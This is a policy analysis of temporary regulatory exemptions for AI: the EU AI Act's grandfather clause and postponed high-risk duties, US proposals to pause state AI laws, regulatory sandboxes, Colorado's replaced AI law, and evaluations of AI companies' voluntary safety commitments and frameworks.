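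Grandfather clauses lasted longer, and ending them required passing a law and then carrying it out.

| Exemption | Granted | Congress ordered its end | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old power plants (sulphur dioxide) | 1970 | 1990 | 2000 |
| High-risk medical devices cleared by comparison | 1976 | 1990 | Mostly by 2018 |
| Existing chemicals | 1976 | 2016 | Still under way |
| State taxes on internet access | 1998 | 2016 | 2020 |

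The first step took between 14 and 40 years. The second step took four years for the internet taxes and ten for the power plants, where Congress set dates that applied to everybody. It took nearly three decades for medical devices, where the FDA had to decide type by type, and the chemical reviews have no foreseeable end. These four clauses may not be typical, because they were important enough for somebody to fight over, though zero-rating in the EU also outlasted case-by-case review.

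## Delays and the grandfather clause in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a grandfather clause for high-risk AI systems that are already on the market when the Act's main duties begin. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed those duties by 12 to 16 months and also moved the clause's cut-off date. Some systems launched during the delay may therefore never have to meet them.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

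The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A stand-alone system is high-risk if the Act lists its use. The listed uses include ranking job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit, and helping police or border officials. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys.

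The company that develops such a system, called the provider in the Act, must manage the risks, check the training data for bias, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. Before launch, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. For most listed uses the provider does the assessment itself, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Employers, banks and others who use high-risk systems have duties too.

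The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products.

### Why lawmakers postponed the duties

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies. Without one, it has to work out for itself how accurate a hiring system must be, or how much testing for bias is enough.

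In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

Governments were also late in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

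In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data-protection bodies asked whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. Parliament and the member governments dropped the link to the standards and made the two latest dates fixed deadlines. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the delay will now run its full length even if the standards are ready early.

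Negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May 2026, according to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026). The deal became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was signed on 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun. According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly.

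The standards really were late, and anyone can check whether that reason for the delay still holds by counting how many have been published. The American "learning period" for private spaceflight never had such a test. But the EU institutions that granted the delay were partly responsible for the standards being late, as they were for the lateness of the law on scanning messages.

Industry groups wanted more than a delay. Parliament's negotiators tried to take all regulated products out of the Act, but Caroli reports that they succeeded for only one of twelve sectors, machinery. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late again, AI in machinery will presumably have no such requirements until it finishes.

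### Article 111, paragraph by paragraph

Article 111 sets the rules for systems and models already on the market. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and amended wording together.

| Paragraph | What it covers | Launched before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and borders | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
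| 2 | High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| 2 | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| 2 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same dates as above | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| 3 | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, with the duty to mark their output as AI-generated |

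Lawmakers left paragraph 1 unchanged and added paragraph 4, which gave providers four extra months to start marking content.

Paragraph 3 concerns frontier AI most directly because it covers the models behind products like ChatGPT. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet them. Models launched before then have a temporary grace period. Developers replace their leading models so often that few of these older models are likely to be in wide use when it ends.

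The exemption in paragraph 2 has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities. The Act's bans, such as the one on certain kinds of manipulation, still apply to exempt systems.

According to the amended preamble, a provider that lawfully sold a single unit of a system before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption therefore covers a design, much as the exemption in the 1976 chemicals law covered whole substances, whereas the American exemption for old power plants covered individual plants.

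### Two hiring systems

Suppose one company launches a system that ranks job applicants in November 2027, and a rival launches a nearly identical one in January 2028. The rival must assess the system's risks, test its data for bias, write the documentation and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The rival must then monitor how the system performs, and its customers must use the system under human oversight.

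Neither the first company nor its customers have these duties on 2 December 2027. If the company never significantly changes the design, it can still sell the system to new employers in 2035, and the duties still won't apply. It would have to comply by August 2030 only if it also intended the system for public authorities. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law would apply to both systems throughout, so a rejected applicant could still sue either employer. She would probably find it harder to prove a case involving the first system, because nobody had to document how it works.

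Under the original dates, both companies would have had to comply from launch. The postponement affects only systems launched in the 16 months between August 2026 and 2 December 2027, which can stay exempt as long as their design does not change significantly. Earlier systems were already exempt, and later ones must comply in full.

The effect depends on how long these systems go unchanged. If companies launch ten of them a month, there will be 160 by the cut-off, with an average age of eight months, which adds up to about 107 years of combined use without the duties. With a simple delay, the total would stop there, but the grandfather clause adds another 160 years for every year the systems go without a significant change. After five years, that comes to 800, more than seven times as much as the delay.

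Lawmakers could have postponed the duties without extending the exemption. The old Article 111 set the cut-off at a fixed date, 2 August 2026. If lawmakers had kept that date, systems launched during the delay would have had to comply when the duties began in December 2027. Instead, they tied the cut-off to whatever date the duties start.

The change was larger for AI in regulated products. On its face, the old wording exempted only products launched before August 2026, although the duties were not due to begin until August 2027. The new wording moves both dates to August 2028, which delays the duties by one year and extends the exemption by two.

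### The critics and the reply

In an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". He argued that it gives companies a reason to launch early, especially with the riskiest systems, because those would otherwise face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring systems, for example, might stay outside it indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that companies would race to release systems before the end of 2027.

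All three spoke in April 2026, before the final deal, which kept the feature they objected to. The data-protection bodies had noted in January that the delay would let more systems qualify for the exemption, and that they had opposed the exemption itself in 2021.

Companies may rush to market less than the critics expect. One sale is enough to secure the exemption, but a company that releases an unfinished product will soon want to change it, and a significant change would end the exemption. The incentive to launch early is strongest for companies whose products are nearly ready, because they could launch a few weeks early and avoid the duties for years.

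The European Commission's *Recital 177* page lists the lawmakers' reasons for exempting old systems: legal certainty, time to adapt, and continuity for people already using the systems. Without an exemption, banks and employers might have had to switch off working software on the day the duties began. It can also seem unfair to impose new requirements on a product that was legal when its maker designed it.

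The fairness argument is strong for a system launched in 2022, but much weaker for one launched in November 2027, more than three years after the Act was published. Kaplow's objection to grandfathering fits the later system well, since its provider could see the duties coming. Providers could answer that they foresaw the duties but not the standards, which didn't exist. That is a good reason to give them more time, as paragraph 2 does for systems for public authorities, which have until August 2030. A similar deadline for private systems would have prevented a sudden shutdown and still ended the exemption.

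Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, exempting systems from the duties does little harm, though it still gives companies that launched early an advantage over later rivals. According to ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*, many in industry welcomed the new dates because they ended months of doubt about when to comply.

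The most practical reply is that software changes too often to stay exempt. A hiring system built on another company's language model may need a new model every year or two, when the old one is withdrawn. On this view, most exempt systems would come under the Act within a few years without further action by lawmakers, though this depends on what counts as a significant change.

### What counts as a significant change

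The preamble of the Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act's definition of the latter, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers changes that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose.

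This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems, which never had a conformity assessment. The provider of a new hiring system can state in its assessment that it will retrain the system monthly on recent applications, and the retraining then doesn't count as a modification. The provider of an exempt system can't do this, so on a strict reading, any retraining that might affect accuracy or bias could end the exemption. On a lenient reading, retraining by the same method leaves the design unchanged, and the exemption could last as long as people want the product.

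Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen is obviously not a significant change. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that can be significant. Replacing the underlying language model is probably significant too, since it changes how the system produces its rankings.

A change of purpose is harder to judge, for example if an employer starts using the hiring system to choose which staff to dismiss. The original preamble mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111 and the preamble of the 2026 regulation mention only design. When a preamble and an article conflict, EU courts follow the article.

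Lawyers already disagree about the test. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, thinks it is not identical to the test for substantial modification, despite what the preamble says. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

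SRD advises companies to record the system's training methods, decision thresholds and technical setup before the cut-off, and then to check whether any later change, however minor, ends the exemption. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the argument that software changes too often for the exemption to last. Companies can choose to change their systems less, as some owners of old American power plants apparently did. A provider might put off an update that would make its rankings fairer, because the update could bring the whole system under the Act.

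The exemption will probably last longest for systems that rarely need updating. A credit-scoring formula that a bank runs on its own computers can work unchanged for years, while a chatbot that interviews applicants probably can't. Makers of medical devices may also change their software slowly, because safety regulators may have to approve the changes.

### What only the market can show

Under Article 111, the exemption for private systems has no end date and will continue unless lawmakers act. The wording doesn't show how many systems will qualify, whether companies will hurry to launch before December 2027, or how long they will leave their designs unchanged. The critics' predictions of a race to launch are plausible but untested.

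Researchers could test those predictions by comparing covered and uncovered uses. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not pure fraud detection, and the same firms often sell both. If launches of credit-scoring systems jump in the autumn of 2027 and launches of fraud-detection systems do not, the deadline is the most likely cause. Vendors' release notes could show whether the exempt systems receive fewer major updates than similar products launched after the cut-off.

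Data on exempt systems will be hard to collect. The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, but providers don't have to register exempt ones, so those will be missing from it. Providers should have records of an exempt system's launch date and original design, but they have no duty to publish them. Lawmakers could still require them to file a one-page notice with the date of first sale. This would cost companies little, and without it nobody will be able to count the exempt systems.

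### The chance of a second delay

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 unless lawmakers intervene again. Preparations are uneven. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments required of some users of high-risk systems, with comments open until 15 January 2027. But the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after launch is due only on 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, and most of the standards are still unfinished. The European ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

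The first postponement took just over eight months from proposal to law, on what Caroli called an exceptionally tight schedule. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose a second one by about the end of March 2027 for it to pass in time. If the standards were still missing then, the Commission could make the same argument as before, but companies that had already paid to comply would have a reason to oppose another delay.

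Another delay would also extend the exemption, because Article 111 now refers to the date on which the duties begin. Every system launched in the meantime would be exempt, and lawmakers would not have to vote on the grandfather clause.

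## Bills and waivers that would suspend AI rules for a fixed term

The EU postponed its own AI rules. In the United States, the main proposals would instead stop states from regulating AI for a fixed term while Congress decides what to do. Since May 2025, Congress has considered bans lasting ten, five and three years but enacted none. Utah and Texas have adopted a narrower exception, in which the state waives rules for selected firms.

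### The idea of a learning period

In May 2024, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" that would bar certain new federal, state and local AI rules for a limited time. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) argued that a pause would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and give policymakers time to find out which problems needed rules. He would have preferred Congress to displace state AI rules permanently, but he doubted that its members could agree on a national framework.

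He counted more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, against 743 in all of 2024, to show that states were moving too fast. Most state bills never become law, so this is a poor measure of the burden on companies. He argues more convincingly that many state bills define "artificial intelligence" differently, and that a start-up selling across the country could face conflicting duties.

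Critics replied that a pause would leave people unprotected. Thierer's *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* answered that consumer-protection, civil-rights and product-defect laws already apply to AI. States could still pass new laws that apply equally to all technologies.

### The ten-year and five-year bars

House Republicans put a ten-year bar on state AI regulation into a large budget bill in May 2025. It went further than Thierer's original idea because it would also have stopped states from enforcing their existing AI laws, though they could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool.

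A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions have to concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the bar on state AI rules to broadband grants. Alvarez argues that Cruz's text put the whole $42.5 billion programme at risk, not only the $500 million that the bill added. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn turned against it, arguing that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar.

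That vote overstates the opposition to a pause, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Alvarez, who opposes a moratorium, also blames the defeat on poor drafting and the budget procedure. Outside a budget bill, supporters need 60 votes in the Senate. Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to block state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which had carried the last spaceflight extension a year earlier, but the bill passed without it.

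President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The order does not itself suspend any state law; each stays in force until a court strikes it down or the state repeals it. The order has no end date, although a later president could revoke it.

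In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of objections from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. The courts had not settled the question by late November.

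### The three-year bar and the bill that followed

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the draft would override state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" until three years after enactment. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws would still apply to developers.

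Unlike the 2025 texts, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed outside auditors. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the disclosure and audit duties would also lapse after three years.

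When the three-year bar on state laws and the federal audits paired with it expired, companies would face state rules again and safety advocates would lose the audits. Both groups might therefore prefer to renew the whole package, so the bar could survive without anyone defending it on its merits.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the objection that a federal rule would set a maximum for the states when it could have set a minimum.

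Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a much narrower bar, which would stop states only from imposing new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office later announced that this change had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group. But the summary mentions no end date for the bar. Congress made a similar trade with the satellite-television licence in 2019, when it narrowed the exception and made what was left permanent.

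The bill puts end dates on the government's emergency powers but not on the limit on the states, which would stay until Congress repealed it. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a dangerous model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a final one, and could renew the final order only with a new finding.

Neither the draft nor the bill had become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that no AI bill from that summer had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of a proposal that would reverse the bar's effect, overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one and leaving stricter ones in place. The current bill expires with this Congress in early January, when Democrats take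 control of the House.

### Testing the precedents

Thierer cites two earlier pauses, the ban on new state taxes on internet access and the learning period for private spaceflight. Neither ended when first scheduled, and he notes that the tax ban became permanent.

These cases show that Congress can pass a pause and that an industry can grow under it, but they are poor evidence that a pause on AI rules would be temporary. However, two cases can't establish how often such pauses last, and a similar measure, the WTO's ban on digital customs duties, has lapsed.

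Alvarez objects that the tax law was far narrower. It dealt with one well-defined activity, whereas the 2025 texts would have reached state rules on employment, health care, housing and elections. The objection holds for the 2025 texts, but much less for the June 2026 draft, which covered only model development. Nor does being narrow make a ban more likely to end. The tax ban became permanent partly because it cost most states so little.

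The House text of 2025 also lacked the spaceflight law's exception for designs that have caused a death or serious injury. After a serious accident involving AI, a state could have enforced its criminal and general laws but could not have written a rule to address the cause.

A bar that looks short by the standards of telephone regulation could give AI companies most of what they want. At the discount factor of 0.9 in Gersen's example, a three-year bar is worth about 27% as much to a company as a permanent one. But AI products age quickly, so an AI company may care much more about the next few years than about later ones. At a discount factor of 0.7, the three-year bar is worth about 66% as much as a permanent one.

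### Whether the gap would outlast the pause

Alvarez doubts that a pause would end with better rules, as intended, because delay in Congress "often means no safeguards at all". Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one. She adds that companies that complain about differing state laws have often been the first to oppose federal privacy bills that would have overridden those laws.

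If the same thing happened with AI, the pause would end with no federal law in place. States that already had AI laws could start enforcing them again, but the others would first have to pass laws and give companies time to prepare. The FAA's slow preparations for spaceflight rules suggest this could take years.

Thierer's best reply is that Congress can pass AI laws during a pause. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A general framework for AI would have many opponents, unlike this narrow measure.

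Thierer and Alvarez also disagree about how policymakers should learn what works. Thierer expects them to watch the market and see which feared harms appear. Alvarez wants states to try different rules, so that Congress can copy the ones that work. Watching an unregulated market can show how much harm AI does, but it can't show what a rule would cost or prevent. A pause on all state rules would therefore leave their effects as uncertain as before, and companies could use that uncertainty to argue for an extension. Policymakers could have learned more under the June 2026 draft, because states could have kept experimenting with rules on the use of AI.

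### Waivers for chosen firms

Waivers and regulatory sandboxes affect far fewer people than a moratorium does, and they leave other firms under the rule for comparison.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, an AI company could ask the White House science office to suspend federal regulations that hindered its product. If the agency responsible for a rule did not respond within 90 days, the office would presume the agency had no objection. This puts the burden of acting on the agency, even if it is short of staff. Congress has not passed the bill.

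| Scheme | Status | Length of a waiver | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (US) | Bill | 2 years | Up to four times, for 10 years in all |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | 12 months | Once, for 12 months |
| Texas | Law since January 2026 | Up to 36 months | For good cause |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Required by law | Depends on the project | If the national authority agrees |
| AI Growth Lab (UK) | Proposed in October 2025 | Limited, length not set | Successful changes could become permanent |

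Utah has the strictest limit, and it has signed only a handful of agreements. One allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew some prescriptions. The office that runs the scheme was due to close in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. Texas requires regular reports from participants, but its law sets no maximum number of extensions.

The EU's sandboxes waive little. Firms that follow the supervising authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the AI Act but remain liable for any damage they cause. The Act required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, but the law that postponed the high-risk duties moved this deadline to 2027.

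The British proposal is the most open about what should happen after a trial. The government would relax specific rules for a limited time and, if the results were good, could make the change permanent by a faster legal route than usual. This is better than repeated renewals that nobody examines, but it depends heavily on who judges the results. Firms that volunteer for a trial are probably more careful than those that would use the relaxed rule later, and officials who championed a trial will be reluctant to call it a failure. Publishing the test for success before the trial starts would reduce both problems because others could check the verdict.

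### What happened to firms in financial sandboxes

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for longer, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. By late 2017 it had received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms had reached testing or were ready to test. It reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group moved towards a wider launch. Most of those that had tested under a restricted licence later obtained a full one.

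Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms entering the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than comparable firms outside it. The regulator chose the participants, so some of the difference may reflect better firms rather than the sandbox. The economists reduced this problem by comparing earlier entrants with firms admitted later, but the strongest firms may have applied first.

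These results suggest that a time limit need not end a promising product, but they are less useful for judging whether exceptions become permanent. A British firm left the sandbox by obtaining the same licence as its competitors, so the end of the trial brought it under the ordinary rules. An AI firm may have no such route. If a state waives a rule that only a doctor may renew a prescription, there is no licence for the software to obtain when the waiver ends. The state has to change the rule or stop the service, and by then patients may rely on it. Utah's two-year limit leaves less time for that reliance to grow than the ten years in Cruz's bill.

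### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. From 1 February 2026, it would have required developers and users of systems that make important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned of "a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to replace the varied state rules with federal ones.

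Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular session of 2025, then moved the start date to 30 June 2026 in a special session that August. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department challenged the law in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notifying people when AI is used in decisions about them. EPIC objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The new duties are due to apply from January 2027.

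The original law therefore never took effect. The delay ended in its replacement, which weakened the postponed duties before anyone had complied with them. Because there was no record of what the duties cost companies or whether they helped job applicants, the argument over the replacement had to rest on predictions, as the FCC's argument over charges for data services did in 1987.

The federal campaign against state AI laws may have hastened the change, but it can't be the only cause. Polis had asked for changes before the executive order, and by May 2025 he had endorsed a federal moratorium, according to Thierer. A court victory for Colorado would not have removed his opposition. The case shows that even a short delay, in this case five months, can matter a great deal when the law's opponents use the time to rewrite it.

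## Audits of voluntary commitments by AI companies

Colorado passed an AI law and then postponed it, whereas Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI safety. Since July 2023, the White House has relied mainly on voluntary commitments from the companies that build the models. Researchers have evaluated some of those commitments, the companies have rewritten others, and California and New York have turned part of them into law.

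### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also agreed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each major model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

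The promises about particular models may cover less than they seem to. The July text limits them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means the day of release, a company could launch its best model yet without having promised to test it, as long as a competitor's model was slightly more powerful. The September text instead compares each new model with the company's own best one, which removes the problem for the later signatories. Their promises still wouldn't cover a cheaper model that only matches the company's best.

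In May 2024, 16 companies went further at a summit in Seoul, each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their frameworks. Each company chose its own limits. Some already had a framework. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before the Paris summit, dates the company's framework to December 2023.

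### A stopgap with no date

Officials described the 2023 commitments as provisional. The July text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them "an important bridge to government action". Fortune (2023) described them as an immediate measure before a longer push for Congress to pass laws. They work as a temporary exception because the government had concluded that companies needed binding duties but accepted promises until it could impose them.

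The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The same words appear in the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Unlike a sunset clause, this condition depends on government action, so the temporary commitments continue if Congress never acts. The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a regulation qualifies.

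In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the companies' voluntary commitments remained in effect. Since January 2026 a California law has covered some of the same issues as those commitments, so a company could argue that its promise to publish model reports has expired. That argument would be much weaker for a promise to reward people who find flaws, which the California law does not require.

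### Grading 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded every signatory. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave a company a point for each question where they found enough evidence in material it had published by the end of 2024.

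The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Companies did worst on the three questions about protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

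A company can score zero without having broken its promise. The companies never promised to publish evidence other than the model reports, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. But the method can also be too generous. One question is whether a company supports efforts to help citizens understand AI, and a large company could probably earn that point with a school programme.

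More importantly, the scores don't show whether the promises changed anything. Companies that sell AI models would have tested them to some extent anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently. The White House set up no such reporting or compliance monitoring in 2023.

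Full marks in an audit of these commitments would not prove that a model was safe to release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the companies did not promise to make a model's release depend on red-team results. A company could test thoroughly, find a serious problem, publish it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

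People can also easily disagree about whether a company has broken its word. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, and under the 2023 text companies promised reports only for "significant" releases. British legislators later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, but the company faced no formal consequence.

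Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the pledges, because it can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. The commission would have to show that the company misled people about something specific, which is difficult when the promise is to "work toward" sharing information.

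### Grading the arrangement

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asked whether promises are a sound way to govern powerful AI even if companies keep them. He rated six existing arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six qualities drawn from political theory, including accountability and whether outsiders can correct the system. The arrangements included American regulation of AI in medical devices, the EU AI Act and the international inspection of nuclear material.

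Voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies did worst, failing on four of the six qualities. On accountability, Rost reasons that outsiders see only what the companies disclose, and nobody can demand an explanation or impose a penalty. The only other failing rating among the 36 went to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, because companies can refuse it access and it cannot block a launch. These are the only two arrangements that depend entirely on the companies' consent.

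These ratings are Rost's own judgements, made with a framework he designed, and he presents them as hypotheses for others to check. He also admits that he can't tell whether the commitments score badly because they are voluntary or because the models are so hard to oversee. A more basic objection is that he holds private promises to a standard meant for public authority, which almost any promise would fail. Still, the ratings explain why a good score from Wang and colleagues offers limited reassurance. OpenAI's 83% describes what the company chose to do, and it gives nobody the power to make the company continue.

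*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published by then on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would accept or to specify when they would stop development. The second omission matters most for the Seoul promise, which has no force unless a company states its limit.

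### How the frameworks changed

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangerous abilities it tests for before release, saying it would handle that risk through its usage rules and monitoring. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

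Anthropic changed its policy in May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security standard to a new model. The revision narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Rost writes that outside observers saw this as a weakening, and that no external body could object or ask for a justification. Google DeepMind expanded its policy that September, adding harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks.

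The largest change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's framework. The first version, from 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. In return, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

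That argument may well be right, but the company could have used it in 2023, when it made the promise. Since then, keeping the promise had come to require a larger sacrifice. As an industry grows, its exemptions become more valuable, so companies defend them, as the data companies did in 1987. Keeping a promise also means giving up more, so companies have more reason to revise it. In both cases the public's protection is likely to weaken just as the technology becomes important.

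Publishing the revisions still has some value. Anthropic and OpenAI had published both the old and new texts, so critics could compare them, which would be impossible with an unannounced change in practice.

### What happened without penalties

The chemical industry tried something similar after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, at the end of the 1980s. Members had to sign up to the codes, but for years nobody outside checked their compliance, and the trade association did not expel companies that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. They suspected that companies with poor records had joined for the reputation.

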